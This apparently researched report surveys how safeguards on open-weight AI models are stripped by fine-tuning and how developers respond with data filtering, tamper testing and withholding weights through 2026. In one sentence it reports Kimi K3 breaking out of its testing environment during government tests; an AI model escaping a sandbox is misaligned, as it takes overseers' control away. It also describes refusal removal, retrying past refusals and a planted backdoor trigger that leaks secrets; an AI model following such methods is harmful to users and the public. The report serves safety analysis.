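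The team then tried to make the model as capable as possible in biology and cybersecurity. It left out AI self-improvement, the third risk OpenAI tracks, because the model was far from the threshold and a little extra training seemed unlikely to change that.

For biology, the team trained gpt-oss to search the web and trained it on public and internal datasets. It compared the result with a non-refusing version of o3, a closed OpenAI model that the company had judged to be below High. It also compared it with three open-weight models from Chinese companies: DeepSeek R1-0528, Kimi K2 and Qwen3 Thinking.

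| Biology test | Task | Altered gpt-oss compared with o3 | Altered gpt-oss compared with other open-weight models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gryphon Free Response | Write long answers about the stages of creating a biological threat | Worse | Within the margin of error of all three |
| Tacit Knowledge | Answer multiple-choice questions on practical know-how | One point better | About level with Kimi K2 |
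| ProtocolQA | Find errors in laboratory procedures | Worse | Slightly better than DeepSeek R1 |
| TroubleshootingBench | Diagnose faults in procedures that are not online | Worse | Better than all three |

The released version scored zero on the Gryphon test because it refused to answer. After harmful training, it beat the expert score of about 20%. But it fell short of experts on ProtocolQA, which tests the ability to find errors in laboratory procedures, even though the team had added training data for that skill. An expert at the 80th percentile scored 54% on that test.

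Most of the improvement in biology came from removing refusals and from better use of the web browser, so much of the ability the attack exposed was already in the model or available to it online. In four further tests run with SecureBio, a nonprofit that works on biological risks, the altered model did about as well as o3 on average. It scored roughly three to five points higher than DeepSeek R1 with a browser.

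Cybersecurity training achieved very little. The team used 264 "capture the flag" challenges, in which the solver breaks into a practice system to find hidden text. Scores on harder challenges kept back for testing rose slightly, but within the margin of error. Every version of gpt-oss scored below o3. In simulated computer networks, which require a longer chain of steps, all the models scored 0% unless they received hints.

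Most failures came from managing time badly, misusing tools and abandoning promising approaches, rather than from a lack of security knowledge. OpenAI had already tried to train the model out of all three habits. Other ways of drawing out its abilities added no more than four percentage points. Wallace and colleagues estimated that an attacker would need 367 attempts per challenge to solve 75% of the professional challenges. That many attempts would be feasible for someone searching for flaws in a private copy of a program, but probably not for someone trying to break into a live system unnoticed.

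### Why OpenAI judged the release acceptable

OpenAI tested whether an attacker could fine-tune gpt-oss-120b to reach the High threshold in biology and chemistry or in cybersecurity. Its internal Safety Advisory Group reviewed the tests and concluded that the fine-tuned model did not reach it. OpenAI also concluded that the release would not significantly advance what open models could do in biology, because on most tests at least one existing open model, without any harmful training, came close to the fine-tuned gpt-oss.

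Neither answer depends on the safeguards holding. OpenAI considered gpt-oss safe enough to publish because its capabilities were below the threshold, and that reasoning would not work for a model that crossed it.

The first answer also relies heavily on comparison with o3. OpenAI had classified o3 as below High, but not by a clear margin on the biology tests. METR (2025) noted that o3 beat the expert level on three of the four biology tests OpenAI used, all except ProtocolQA. In July 2025 OpenAI treated its next major product, ChatGPT Agent, as High in biology. A model slightly weaker than o3 could therefore be quite close to the High threshold, which OpenAI has not published.

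The comparison with other open models is more reliable. The team did not give those models harmful training or the same tools, so it probably underestimated what an attacker could do with them, and gpt-oss may have added even less than the tests suggest. But if each developer justifies a release by comparing it with the previous one, a series of small increases can take open models past the threshold without any single release looking important. Wallace and colleagues make this point, and advise developers to consider the total risk as well as the increase from each release.

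They also listed reasons a real attacker might do better. Their own training data were small and incomplete, their tools were simple, and they had not tried putting back the documents the filter had removed, which they thought might increase the model's abilities further.

### METR's review

OpenAI showed METR and other outside reviewers an early draft of the study, with preliminary results from its o4-mini model, before finishing the tests on gpt-oss. METR made 17 recommendations and marked six as urgent. It judged that OpenAI had carried out eight and partly addressed one more. OpenAI said it had adopted nine.

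Some of these made the test harder on OpenAI's model. METR asked for training data closer to the ProtocolQA questions, and the team added it. METR also asked for further checks on ProtocolQA itself. An earlier version had overstated the models' performance, so OpenAI corrected it and reran all the models.

OpenAI only partly addressed one urgent recommendation, which was to explain what would lead it to rate a model High. It replied that it weighs test results, likely threats, safeguards and other evidence together. When METR raised the matter again, OpenAI said it had set internal thresholds for biology and chemistry in advance, but it did not disclose them or the reasoning behind them. Outsiders can see the altered model's scores but can't check how OpenAI judged them.

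OpenAI also kept the review narrow. It accepted only suggestions it could carry out within 14 business days, and METR did not assess whether releasing the weights was a good idea. The threat model left out organisations with more resources than the assumed attacker, such as a biology company that retrains the model extensively for legitimate work and then publishes the result. An earlier version of the guidelines had invited suggestions about safeguards as well as tests. METR made one low-priority suggestion about safeguards, which OpenAI did not adopt.

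METR worked under a nondisclosure agreement and needed OpenAI's approval to publish its account. At OpenAI's request, it removed a passage comparing the draft with the published paper, but says it didn't change its conclusions.

### Why OpenAI's filtering seemed to have little effect

Wallace and colleagues also checked whether removing biology text had made gpt-oss worse at biology. They compared it with o4-mini, a closed OpenAI model with similar scores on general tests. OpenAI had not cut o4-mini's biology data in the same way, so the researchers expected o4-mini to do better on the biology tests. After they removed the refusals from both models, the two scored about the same on those tests.

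They concluded that the filtering had produced no "easy wins". They also suggested a more hopeful reading, that attackers might gain little from training gpt-oss on additional biology text, but they did not test this.

The apparent conflict with *Deep Ignorance* may come from differences between the experiments. O'Brien and colleagues compared models that differed only in the missing documents, while OpenAI compared two commercial models that may differ in many other respects. The main data difference Wallace and colleagues describe is that gpt-oss was trained on about half as much biology text. A model may learn a fact nearly as well from half the documents that mention it, but it would have little to learn from if almost all of them were removed.

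Casper and colleagues see the two results as a sign that filtering can work, but that its success depends on how a developer does it. They add that model cards often omit how much text a filter removed and how much computing it took, which makes precise comparisons difficult.

### Anthropic tests filtering for a closed model

Two weeks after the gpt-oss release, Anthropic published a more controlled experiment. In *Enhancing Model Safety through Pretraining Data Filtering*, Chen, Tucker and colleagues (2025) trained pairs of models from scratch, one on ordinary data and the other on data without harmful CBRN material. Both models in a pair saw the same number of examples. Anjali Gopal, one of the eleven co-authors, had also worked on WMDP, the team's test of hazardous knowledge.

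The team began by comparing six methods of recognising harmful documents. It had no labelled examples to test them on, so it had the chatbot Claude 3.5 Sonnet write some. Sonnet answered WMDP questions to produce harmful documents, and ordinary chemistry and biology questions to produce harmless ones. The team then gave most of the methods an F1 score, which is high only if a method makes few errors of either kind:

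F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

Precision is the share of flagged documents that are harmful, and recall is the share of harmful documents that the method flags. Sonnet scored highest, at 0.96, when given written instructions on what to flag. A much smaller model fine-tuned for the job scored 0.94. Running Sonnet on the entire pretraining corpus would have cost too much, so the team used the small model and, in one version, added a second judgment from Sonnet.

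The second opinion made the filter useless, and a model trained on the resulting data knew slightly more hazardous material than one trained without any filter. Chen and colleagues suspect that real documents differ too much from the ones Sonnet had written. The team discovered the problem only by pretraining models, and testing only the classifier would have led them to choose the wrong method. They decided to use the small classifier alone.

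The filter lowered the WMDP score from 33.7% to 30.8%, each with an uncertainty of 0.4 points. Measured from the 25% expected from guessing, the share of hazardous knowledge that remained was:

(30.8 − 25) / (33.7 − 25) ≈ 0.67

The filter thus removed about a third of the unfiltered model's lead over guessing. On a corrected set of biology questions, the filters in *Deep Ignorance* removed roughly half. In both studies the unfiltered model scored fairly low. Anthropic's was less than nine points above guessing, and the company described the model's size only as "medium". The result may not hold for the much more capable models that Anthropic sells.

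The team found no significant loss of ability in general knowledge, prose, code or harmless chemistry and biology at the filter setting it chose. Results in mathematics were noisier, and the filter appeared to help at some settings and hurt at others. A developer can adjust the filter by changing how harmful a document must seem before the classifier removes it. A stricter filter removes more hazardous text but is also more likely to remove useful science.

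### Why a closed lab would filter

Anthropic keeps its weights private, so it can rely on refusals, monitoring and account bans. Filtering the training data adds protection in case those fail, because a jailbreak that gets past a refusal can't make a model reveal something it never learned. Chen and colleagues connect the filtering work to Anthropic's safety framework, the Responsible Scaling Policy, which commits the company to limiting the spread of harmful information by its models.

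They also suggest that developers could filter out research papers that describe how an AI system might deceive its overseers or sabotage their work. A model trained without those papers might be less able, and less inclined, to do either.

Chen and colleagues didn't test how quickly an attacker could teach the model what the filter removed. That question is less pressing for a closed lab, because it matters mainly if someone steals the lab's weights. They left it to future work to measure how much knowledge fine-tuning or information in the prompt could restore, and cited *Deep Ignorance*, which had just tested both. They also don't say whether Anthropic has used the filter on a model it offers to customers.

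### Google's open models and its researchers

Google had more reason than Anthropic to study tampering, because it published the weights of its Gemma models. The documentation for Gemma 3, released in 2025, contains one to three sentences about choosing training data for safety, according to Casper and colleagues, and nothing about tamper-resistant training or testing the model after tampering.

Google had earlier handled harmful training data differently in PaLM 2, a closed model released in 2023. It used conditional training, which keeps the harmful text but marks it with special labels. The developer can then use the labels to steer the finished model away from such text. Chen and colleagues point out that a model trained this way still learns the harmful material. Someone with the weights could presumably use the same labels to prompt the model for it.

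Google employees also worked on tampering outside the company's own releases. They co-authored the Princeton study that retested TAR and RepNoise, defences developed by other people. The study did not propose a new defence.

### What ten open-weight developers reported

In the autumn of 2025, Casper and colleagues checked how common these practices were. Among organisations that had released a general-purpose model that year, they chose the ten with the most downloads on Hugging Face, a website where developers share models. They read the documentation for each organisation's most downloaded model family. None of the ten families was Llama.

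| Model family | Developer | Description of safety-related data curation |
|---|---|---|
| Granite 3.3 | IBM | A dedicated section |
| gpt-oss | OpenAI | A paragraph |
| Nemotron Nano | NVIDIA | A paragraph |
| Phi-4 | Microsoft | A paragraph |
| Gemma 3 | Google | One to three sentences |
| Qwen3 | Alibaba | One to three sentences |
| DeepSeek-R1 | DeepSeek | No mention |
| EXAONE Deep | LG AI Research | No mention |
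| LLaDA 8B | GSAI-ML | No mention |
| GLM-4.5 | Z.ai | No mention |

None of the ten developers mentioned tamper-resistant training. Only OpenAI reported tests of what its model could do after tampering, and Casper and colleagues knew of no other frontier open-weight model whose developer had published such tests before release. They also examined image and video generators that people often use to make deepfakes. Only FLUX and Wan2.x came with even a brief description of safety-related data curation.

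The table probably overstates how common filtering was, because some of the descriptions are about data for later safety training, not the removal of dangerous text from pretraining data. A longer description means only that the developer disclosed more, not that its method worked better.

The survey could also miss work that developers did not disclose, and Casper and colleagues caution that "No mention" does not mean a developer did nothing. They suggest that developers may not be using these methods, may be using them without saying so, or may not have effective methods to use. The last explanation is plausible for tamper-resistant training, since few companies would accept the loss of ability that TAR caused.

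None of the paper's 22 authors lists a frontier lab as an affiliation. Most work at universities, nonprofits or UK AISI, and one works at Hugging Face. Affiliations don't include board seats, advisory roles or previous jobs, so they don't rule out other ties to the labs. In the acknowledgements, the authors thank Nicholas Carlini, a Google-affiliated co-author of the Princeton retest, for discussing drafts. Several authors work on durable safeguards, so they have an interest in seeing more research on them.

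### What each lab left to others

The published evidence suggests that Meta left more of this work to outsiders than any other frontier lab did. Outside researchers measured how easily people could remove its models' safeguards and tried to build stronger ones, usually testing them on Llama. There is little evidence about Meta's internal work, but the company had at least looked into filtering.

Google DeepMind staff helped expose weaknesses in other people's defences, but the company said little about how it protected its own open models.

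Anthropic did research on filtering and paid for the pretraining it required. That research didn't address tampering, which is understandable for a company that wasn't publishing weights. *Deep Ignorance* took up that question. Anthropic, Google and OpenAI also contributed to the AI Safety Fund, which asked outsiders for tamper-resistant models.

OpenAI did its own testing, assumed a much richer attacker than university researchers had assumed, and published the results, but it left the defence to those researchers. Wallace and colleagues warned that even small open models might reach the High threshold if progress continued at the same pace. They wrote that developers would then probably need new methods, including ways to stop users from training a model for certain tasks. As examples they cited *Self-Destructing Models*, TAR and two of the Georgia Tech papers, none of which came from a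 frontier lab.

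## Open-weight developers start to filter, fund and withhold, 2026

In 2026 several developers of open-weight models began to treat a model's hacking ability as a reason to change it before release or keep its weights private. Moonshot AI, a Beijing company, removed hacking material from part of the training of Kimi K3.1 Pro. Alibaba held back the weights of its flagship Qwen model, and DeepSeek set out conditions under which it would do the same. Thinking Machines, an American company, offered outside researchers computing credits for work on safeguards, including tamper-resistant training. The measures journalists reported from the Chinese developers did not include tamper-resistant training.

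### Open models catch up at hacking

UK AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, from July 2026, estimates that two leading open-weight models trailed the best closed ones by 4 to 7 months. The institute had measured a lag of 6 to 10 months for open models released between January and September 2025.

It tested the models on 70 short tasks, such as finding a flaw in a program or breaking a cipher, with five attempts at each. It also tested them on a simulated attack on a company network of about 20 machines, which had 32 steps and would take a human expert roughly 20 hours.

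| Open-weight model | Closest closed model on the short tasks | Result on the simulated network |
|---|---|---|
| GLM-5.2, from Z.AI | Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.3-Codex, released 4 months earlier | Got as far as Claude Opus 4.5, released almost 7 months earlier |
| DeepSeek V4-Pro | Claude Opus 4.5, released 5 months earlier | Fell short of Claude Sonnet 4.5, released 7 months earlier |

Sonnet 4.5 was not among the best models at hacking even at release, so V4-Pro's lag on the network may be longer than seven months. AISI gave the network results less weight because it had fewer networks than short tasks. A model may also stall on a network because it plans badly over many steps, not because it lacks hacking skill. The simulated networks had no defenders.

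Low prices partly make up for the lag. At the developers' advertised rates, one long attempt on the network cost about $85 with either Opus model, $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with V4-Pro. An attacker who needs only one success could therefore run V4-Pro about 70 times for the price of one run with Opus.

Safeguards hardly hindered the testers. V4-Pro occasionally refused a task, but the testers overcame these refusals by asking again a few times and did not need to tamper with the weights.

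The institute sees the lag as time for defenders to prepare before similar abilities become available without the same safeguards. It warned that the figure does not predict whether open models will match the large jump that two closed models, Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5, made in April 2026. It also made little effort to get the best performance from the open models, so the real lag may be slightly shorter.

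Moonshot released Kimi K3 on July 16 and planned to publish its weights by July 27. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026), a joint study by UK AISI and the American government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation, found K3 well below the latest closed models. But K3 beat GLM-5.2 to become the strongest open-weight model at hacking, according to The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin*. Its safeguards did not stop it from helping with attacks.

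### Thinking Machines offers credits

Thinking Machines offered grants in *Announcing Safety Research Grants* after releasing two open-weight models, Inkling and Inkling-Small. Each grant is worth up to $50,000 in credits for Tinker, the company's service for fine-tuning models. The company listed seven research directions, three of which directly concern durable safeguards, and said it would consider others.

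Thinking Machines acknowledged that it is hard to predict what a model will learn from any single document, and that good labels often require scarce experts. It asked for classifiers that catch most of the hazardous text in training data without discarding much ordinary science, and that still work when someone paraphrases or disguises the text. In 2025, one of Anthropic's filters had looked good on artificial documents but failed on real ones.

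The company prefers to test a filter by training a model on the data that passes it, then measuring what dangerous abilities the model can still acquire. But fine-tuning a finished model differs from pretraining one from scratch, because the finished model may already know the subject. An experiment like *Deep Ignorance*, in which the model never saw most of the hazardous text, needs a pretraining run that these credits would not cover.

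Another direction is tamper-resistant training, which Thinking Machines wants to survive both deliberate attacks and ordinary fine-tuning by well-meaning customers. It suggested training against simulated attacks, as the TAR team had done, and then testing with kinds of attack not used in training. TAR had failed against such attacks. The company also invited negative results, including proofs that some protection is impossible, which researchers might otherwise have little incentive to pursue.

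The third is measuring worst-case risk. Thinking Machines asked how quickly safeguards weaken as an attacker uses more time, data or computing power. The Princeton team that retested TAR had asked developers for much the same information in 2024. The company also asked whether small, cheap experiments can predict the results of large ones. If they can, university groups could study safeguards for models they cannot afford to train.

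A $50,000 grant is small compared with the budgets of earlier projects. The pretraining contract for *Deep Ignorance* was worth $476,000. WMDP, the test of hazardous knowledge, cost over $200,000 to develop, presumably much of it for experts' time, which computing credits cannot buy. The AI Safety Fund planned biosecurity grants of at least $350,000 each, in money that could pay salaries.

Attacks are much cheaper. Lermen and colleagues spent less than $200 to remove the safety training from the largest Llama 2 model, so the credits could pay for many experiments of that size. That makes the credits better suited to breaking and testing safeguards, or trying out new ones on a small scale, than to producing a protected model that a company could release. Thinking Machines did not say how many grants it would make.

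### How Moonshot filtered Kimi K3.1 Pro

Moonshot introduced Kimi K3.1 Pro on October 24, 2026. The Indian Express reported that the company had removed hacking-related material from the model's training corpus and reinforcement-learning environments while keeping general programming skills. Moonshot said it aimed not to publish weights that would "extend the absolute frontier of cyber capability".

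A reinforcement-learning environment is a software setting in which a model attempts tasks and receives a reward when it succeeds. An environment for security research might reward the model for finding a flaw in a program. Moonshot removed such practice tasks as well as text, whereas *Deep Ignorance* and Anthropic's experiment had filtered only text.

The hacking material had entered the mid-training data, according to The News International's *Moonshot AI restricts open-weight hacking ability in new Kimi model*. Mid-training follows the main pretraining run and uses a smaller, more carefully chosen body of text. Moonshot built K3.1 Pro on top of K3, according to a Chinese news report, IT之家's *月之暗面 2.8 万亿参数 Kimi K3.1 Pro 开放权重，登顶 Agent Arena 开源模型榜*. K3 was already good at hacking, so a filter on later training can limit what the new model adds to that ability but does not erase what K3 had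 learned.

Moonshot measured the effect by comparing K3.1 Pro with a similar version trained without the precautions. On a test of finding and exploiting software flaws in a controlled environment, K3.1 Pro scored 81.0%, compared with 90.5% for the unfiltered version. K3.1 Pro still did better than K3, according to The Indian Express, which added that nobody had independently verified the results.

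Moonshot published the weights on November 4 (November 5 in Beijing), as Metro Libre's *Moonshot AI publica los pesos abiertos de Kimi K3.1 Pro* confirms. The licence lets people modify, fine-tune and redistribute the model. Its two special conditions apply to businesses with large revenues or very many users, and neither concerns tampering.

No outside team is known to have published a hacking test of the released weights by early December. Testers could measure how well the model hacks and how easily further training improves that ability, but they could confirm the drop from 90.5% only if Moonshot also gave them the unfiltered version.

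### What a fall of 9.5 points means

One strength of Moonshot's comparison is that it used two versions of the same model, whereas OpenAI had compared gpt-oss with a different model. This makes the precautions a more plausible cause of the difference.

The size of that difference depends on the measure. The filtered model scored about a tenth lower and still solved about four problems in five, but the share it failed to solve doubled, from 9.5% to 19%.

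The test may also have been very small. Moonshot's table, which IT之家 reproduced, gives scores on the same test for two other Chinese models: 85.7% for DeepSeek V4.1 Flash and 57.1% for GLM-5.3. Suppose the test contains 21 problems. Then:

- 19 / 21 = 90.5% (K3.1 Pro without the precautions)
- 18 / 21 = 85.7% (DeepSeek V4.1 Flash)
- 17 / 21 = 81.0% (K3.1 Pro as released)
- 12 / 21 = 57.1% (GLM-5.3)

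All four scores are consistent with a test of 21 problems. They also fit a test of 42 problems and some larger ones, so the figure of 21 is an inference. If it is right, filtering changed the score by only two problems, a gap that could easily arise by chance.

On either reading, the filtered model scored below V4.1 Flash and the unfiltered one scored above it. The filter may therefore have kept Moonshot from publishing the strongest Chinese model on this test, but the filtered model available to attackers was not weak.

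Results on ExploitBench, a public test from Carnegie Mellon University, support the same conclusion. The test uses 41 flaws in the part of Google's Chrome browser that runs code from web pages, and measures how far a model gets towards exploiting them. In July the leading American models averaged 76.2% when the British and American governments ran the test, according to The Decoder. Moonshot's October table lists K3.1 Pro at 74.7%, Claude Fable 5.1 at 83.0%, Claude Opus 5.5 at 91.0% and GPT-6 Astra at 100%. The governments and Moonshot may have set up the test differently, so the figures are only roughly comparable. Still, they suggest that a filtered open model had come close to the level of the best closed models about three months earlier.

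The closed models scored higher than K3.1 Pro, so Moonshot has some justification for saying it did not extend the absolute frontier. But K3.1 Pro's users don't have to get past the monitoring and account checks that users of closed models face. A promise to stay behind the best closed model also lets an open model become more dangerous each time the closed ones improve.

Moonshot's published comparison does not cover tampering. To learn whether the filter is a durable safeguard, someone would have to train K3.1 Pro on the missing material and see how quickly its score returned to 90.5%. Restoring the score would probably be fairly easy, because the model kept its programming skills and much of the relevant material is public. The model also accepts about a million tokens at a time, so an attacker could put a large amount of security documentation in the prompt without changing the weights.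 *Deep Ignorance* found that filtered models could use hazardous text supplied this way.

Further training on hacking might add little, as OpenAI found with gpt-oss. But if a model fails at hacking mainly because it plans badly, filtering security texts out of its training data will do little to prevent hacking once its planning improves.

The model's size is a more practical obstacle. K3.1 Pro has 2.8 trillion weights, which take up about 5.6 terabytes at full precision and 1.4 terabytes when heavily compressed, far more than an ordinary home computer can handle. A single GPU was enough to tamper with Llama 3 70B, but tampering with K3.1 Pro would require a cluster, which a well-funded attacker could rent.

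### Tencent, Z.AI and Alibaba

Other Chinese developers took precautions against hacking at about the same time, Ding and Anderson reported in November. Some of these measures change the model, some assess it, and others keep it private.

| Developer | Model | What it did | What someone with a download gets |
|---|---|---|---|
| Moonshot | Kimi K3.1 Pro | Filtered hacking material out of later training | A model that scored somewhat lower on the company's own test |
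| Tencent | Hy4 | Reduced the model's hacking functions before release | A model with reduced functions, by an unspecified method |
| Z.AI | GLM-5.3 | Carried out security reviews and warned organisations about flaws in their systems | The model, with no reported reduction in ability |
| Alibaba | Latest flagship Qwen | Did not publish the weights | Nothing |

Ding and Anderson describe Tencent's approach as similar to Moonshot's, which suggests filtering. If Tencent instead only trained Hy4 to refuse, an attacker could probably undo that training easily. Yao Shunyu, Tencent's chief AI scientist and a former OpenAI employee, said at an event in Hong Kong that models would soon be skilled enough at hacking, and later at biology, to do real harm.

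Z.AI sent its warnings before it published GLM-5.3 in August. The warnings reduce the harm a tampered model can do, because an attacker can't use a flaw that an organisation has already fixed, but they don't prevent tampering. They protect only the organisations that received a warning and acted on it.

Withholding is the one measure in the table that an attacker cannot undo with further training, unless somebody leaks or steals the weights. It also keeps the model from everyone who would have used it for research or private work, and it suits a company that wants customers to pay for access. Ding and Anderson place Alibaba's decision among the safety measures but quote no reason from the company, so its motive is uncertain. Alibaba still released a smaller open model, Qwen4-35B-A3B, in December, according to a headline carried by TechNode's *DeepSeek sets safety conditions for releasing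 its most capable model weights* (2026).

Xiaojian Li, who founded the safety company Fangcun AI, told Ding and Anderson that removing hacking material is a good compromise between cost and effectiveness. He added that no existing method can eliminate a model's risk.

### China's draft export controls

In August, Webster (2026) observed in *Will China Crack Down on Open-Weight Models?* that people had expected the Chinese government to restrict open models since DeepSeek's success in January 2025. Companies had nevertheless kept publishing them. In October the Ministry of Commerce proposed rules that could change this.

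The draft would ban exports of AI technology that generates malware or alters it to escape detection, and restrict tools that use AI to find software flaws, according to The Indian Express. The ministry cited the danger to critical infrastructure, the defence industry and core government systems. Ding and Anderson add that language models the government considers "world-leading" could face limits on deployment abroad. The draft was still open for public comment in late October.

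A model that anyone in the world can download is an obvious candidate for such rules, but much depends on how officials define the restricted technology. A model uses the same skill to find a flaw for an attacker as for a programmer who wants to fix it. A developer unsure whether the rules cover its model has reason to weaken the model's hacking skills or withhold its weights.

The draft is unlikely to be the original reason for Moonshot's filter. The ministry published it only about a week before Moonshot announced K3.1 Pro, and the company must have chosen its training data well before that. Moonshot may have known that rules were coming, or had its own reasons. In the same month, the security company CrowdStrike reported that hackers had used a DeepSeek model against organisations in 14 countries. Kimi K3 had also broken out of its testing environment during the British institute's tests,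 although it did not attack other companies.

Charles Li of TeamT5, which tracks hacking in the Asia-Pacific region, offered another explanation for the government's interest, telling Ding and Anderson that Beijing increasingly regards these abilities as strategic assets. If he is right, the rule is partly meant to keep a useful technology from foreigners, and it could do that without requiring protections that survive tampering. Neither account of the draft mentions such a requirement.

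### DeepSeek sets conditions for publishing weights

DeepSeek went further than its competitors by publishing a general policy. In *刚刚，DeepSeek改写规则！不是所有模型都能开源*, the Chinese journalist 程 (2026) describes the 12-page summary the company released on December 3, 2026. The policy covers cyberattacks, chemical and biological risks, harmful manipulation, and loss of control over AI. DeepSeek will assign each new model to one of three tiers for each risk.

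| Tier | The model's standing in that area | Conditions for publishing the weights |
|---|---|---|
| L1 | Below the strongest open-weight model in DeepSeek's comparison group | DeepSeek may publish |
| L2 | Level with that model or above it, but below the world's leading models | Analysis against DeepSeek's red lines, strict safeguards, tests without guardrails, consideration of a staged release, and approval by an ethics committee |
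| L3 | Level with the world's leading models or above them | No publication unless the analysis finds a documented safety margin between the remaining risk and the red lines |

At L2, DeepSeek will give priority to safeguards that still work after release. This comes close to a requirement for durable safeguards, and shows that DeepSeek recognises a filter on its website does not protect a downloaded copy. But the safeguards it lists are mostly familiar. It will screen and clean its pretraining data, train the model to behave safely, put filters around its own service, publish a model card, and write a licence that forbids harmful uses. Of these, only data filtering has much evidence of surviving fine-tuning. 程's account does not mention tamper-resistant training.

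The tests without guardrails may also show less about safety than they seem to. TechNode explains that DeepSeek must test the model without the safeguards that surround its online service, as a person who downloaded it would run it. That is a sensible minimum, but a tampering evaluation, like OpenAI's of gpt-oss, involves fine-tuning the model before testing it. A DeepSeek model could look safe without guardrails because it still refuses harmful requests, yet an attacker could remove those refusals by fine-tuning it for a few minutes.

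The tiers compare a model with other models, so the standard will change as those models improve. When a competitor publishes a stronger open model, DeepSeek can publish a stronger one too and remain in L1. Researchers at OpenAI warned in 2025 that many small increases in risk like this could add up to a serious one. DeepSeek has at least partly anticipated the problem, because its assessors must record a model's cumulative contribution to a risk as well as what it adds by itself.

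The ethics committee has at least seven members, drawn from management and DeepSeek's safety, legal, policy, model, product and operations teams. All of them evidently work for the company, so the committee's approval is not an outside check. DeepSeek also asked Concordia AI, a Chinese safety organisation, to assess its V4-Pro model independently, and Concordia published the results on November 25. 程 points out that it is not yet clear whether DeepSeek will continue the tests or how it will measure a safety margin.

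DeepSeek's written commitment to withhold some weights is still a considerable change, though the company insists that it will continue to publish others. It did not appear to have tested V3.2's safety before releasing it, according to Transformer's *The problem with DeepSeek*.

### Controls for the companies that use open models

In a joint paper, Microsoft and NVIDIA warned businesses that if they run open-weight models on their own computers, they may have to supply protections that a closed service would have provided. Help Net Security summarises the advice in *With open-weight AI, more of the security burden falls on enterprises*.

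A business should first establish where its copy of a model came from. The developer can attach a cryptographic signature to the file, which the business can use to confirm that nobody has altered it. Testing the model's behaviour is not enough, because the tests may never trigger a planted backdoor. The security company ProjectDiscovery demonstrated this risk with a small Qwen model. Its researchers used a public dataset and a rented GPU to make the model disclose a software project's passwords and keys when its input contained a hidden trigger.

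Microsoft and NVIDIA also warn that fine-tuning, merging or compressing a model can weaken its protections without reducing its performance. They recommend layered controls that a business can update quickly, such as input and output filters, access limits and human supervision. New weights take longer to prepare and distribute than new filters.

This advice addresses the accidental loss of safeguards that Qi and colleagues measured in 2023. It can protect an honest company and its customers, but it offers no defence against someone who downloads a model to misuse it, since that person will leave the filters out. Both companies publish open-weight models, so the division of work they describe leaves their users responsible for much of what durable safeguards would require of developers.

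### O'Brien's second thoughts about filtering

Kyle O'Brien built the filters for *Deep Ignorance*. In autumn 2026, as developers began adopting filtering, he argued that it cannot make an open-weight model safe on its own. An attacker can fine-tune the model on the filtered subject or put the information in the prompt, both of which his study had documented. He thought aggressive filtering might work for a while but would fail as models became more capable.

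O'Brien thinks a lasting solution would prevent a model from learning the dangerous subject, even if an attacker tries to teach it, and from reasoning about the subject when the prompt contains text on it. Nobody knows how to do this, and he expects it to require new science, not just more computing for existing methods. He urged developers to invest in tamper-resistant techniques immediately if they feared that dangerous abilities would end open releases.

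O'Brien also thought his paper had been too favourable to filtering. It had reported the weaknesses, but he now believed it should have presented them as the main finding for open-weight models. He no longer accepted the paper's argument that a person with a search tool could do without the model, because AI agents had since begun doing long pieces of work by themselves. He can program, yet agents that run his experiments day and night help him a great deal. By the same reasoning, a filtered model that can read a technical manual and carry out the instructions may help even someone who could have found the manual alone.

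An objection raised when the team presented *Deep Ignorance* in 2025 supports him. One reader asked whether a model that knew enough ordinary chemistry and physics could work out the missing facts. The small models in the study probably could not have done so, but a much stronger model might, and preventing that would be hard without removing knowledge that honest users need.

Some people who replied to O'Brien in 2026 disagreed with him. One thought that companies that advertise filtering usually release a poor model under the name of a good one, so their filters hardly matter. This reader called the practice "openwashing", accused Meta of it over its Muse Spark Open model, and expected Moonshot's weights to be inconsequential when they appeared. O'Brien replied that K3.1 Pro was too capable to dismiss. He conceded that one could accuse Moonshot of exaggerating its safety work, since the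 effect on its private test was weak and the headlines left this out.

The evidence since then favours O'Brien's view of the model's importance. On the day the weights came out, K3.1 Pro ranked first among open-weight models and thirteenth overall on Agent Arena, which scores how well models carry out real users' tasks. The ranking drew on more than 17,500 sessions, according to IT之家. Most of these probably took place on Moonshot's service before anyone could download the model, so the ranking doesn't prove that the published weights perform equally well.

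Another person had become more optimistic about filtering. Someone else had seen few open-weight developers discuss it and asked which companies were treating it as a complete solution. The question is fair, since Moonshot claimed only to have avoided extending the frontier, and DeepSeek lists filtering as one of several precautions.

O'Brien's complaint that developers have neglected the harder science is better supported. Casper and colleagues examined ten open-weight developers in 2025 and found no mention of tamper-resistant training. A year later, the reported precautions at Moonshot, Tencent, Z.AI, Alibaba and DeepSeek did not include it either. Thinking Machines listed it among the research it would support, but asked outsiders to do the work.

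## Why the work was divided this way

Between 2023 and 2026, universities and nonprofits designed nearly all the published methods of tamper-resistant training. Frontier labs studied data filtering, and one tested its own model after tampering. The two explanations that best fit this record are that a company that keeps its weights private gains little from protection against retraining, and that a company that publishes them pays for protection that mostly benefits other people. Cost explains only why so few researchers outside those labs tested filtering. In the largest open study, pretraining one model took about 460 times as much GPU time as attacking it.

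Some funders and researchers have explained their choices, but no frontier lab appears to have published its reasons for leaving tamper-resistant training to others, so the labs' motives mostly have to be inferred. Several explanations could be true at once, but they make different predictions.

| Explanation | What one would expect to see |
|---|---|
| Closed labs can rely on filters and monitoring | Labs study tampering only when they plan to publish weights |
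| Open-weight developers pay and the public benefits | Developers adopt cheap safeguards and avoid those that weaken the product |
| Pretraining is too expensive for most outsiders | Outsiders work on finished models, and richer institutions test filtering |
| Funders cared more about misalignment | Little grant money goes to durable safeguards |
| Defences kept failing | Researchers propose fewer defences after 2024 |
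| Labs did the work in private | Some released models resist tampering, even if nobody documented why |

### What a closed lab gains

A closed lab already has filters and monitoring, so resistance to fine-tuning helps it only if someone steals the weights or misuses its fine-tuning service. Anthropic, which keeps its weights private, nevertheless ran a careful experiment on filtering in 2025.

That is less of an exception than it seems, because filtering also limits what a jailbreak can reveal. O'Brien and colleagues add that filtered models can still use hazardous documents placed in the prompt, so a company running a closed service could give trusted scientists access to a database of such documents and withhold it from everyone else. In an open-weight model this ability is a weakness, because anyone can supply the documents.

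Monitoring also has gaps. CSET noted that some customers prefer that a company not keep their data, which leaves it less to inspect. A closed lab therefore has reasons to want some protection inside the model. Anthropic studied a kind that would help its ordinary service but did not test how well it survives fine-tuning.

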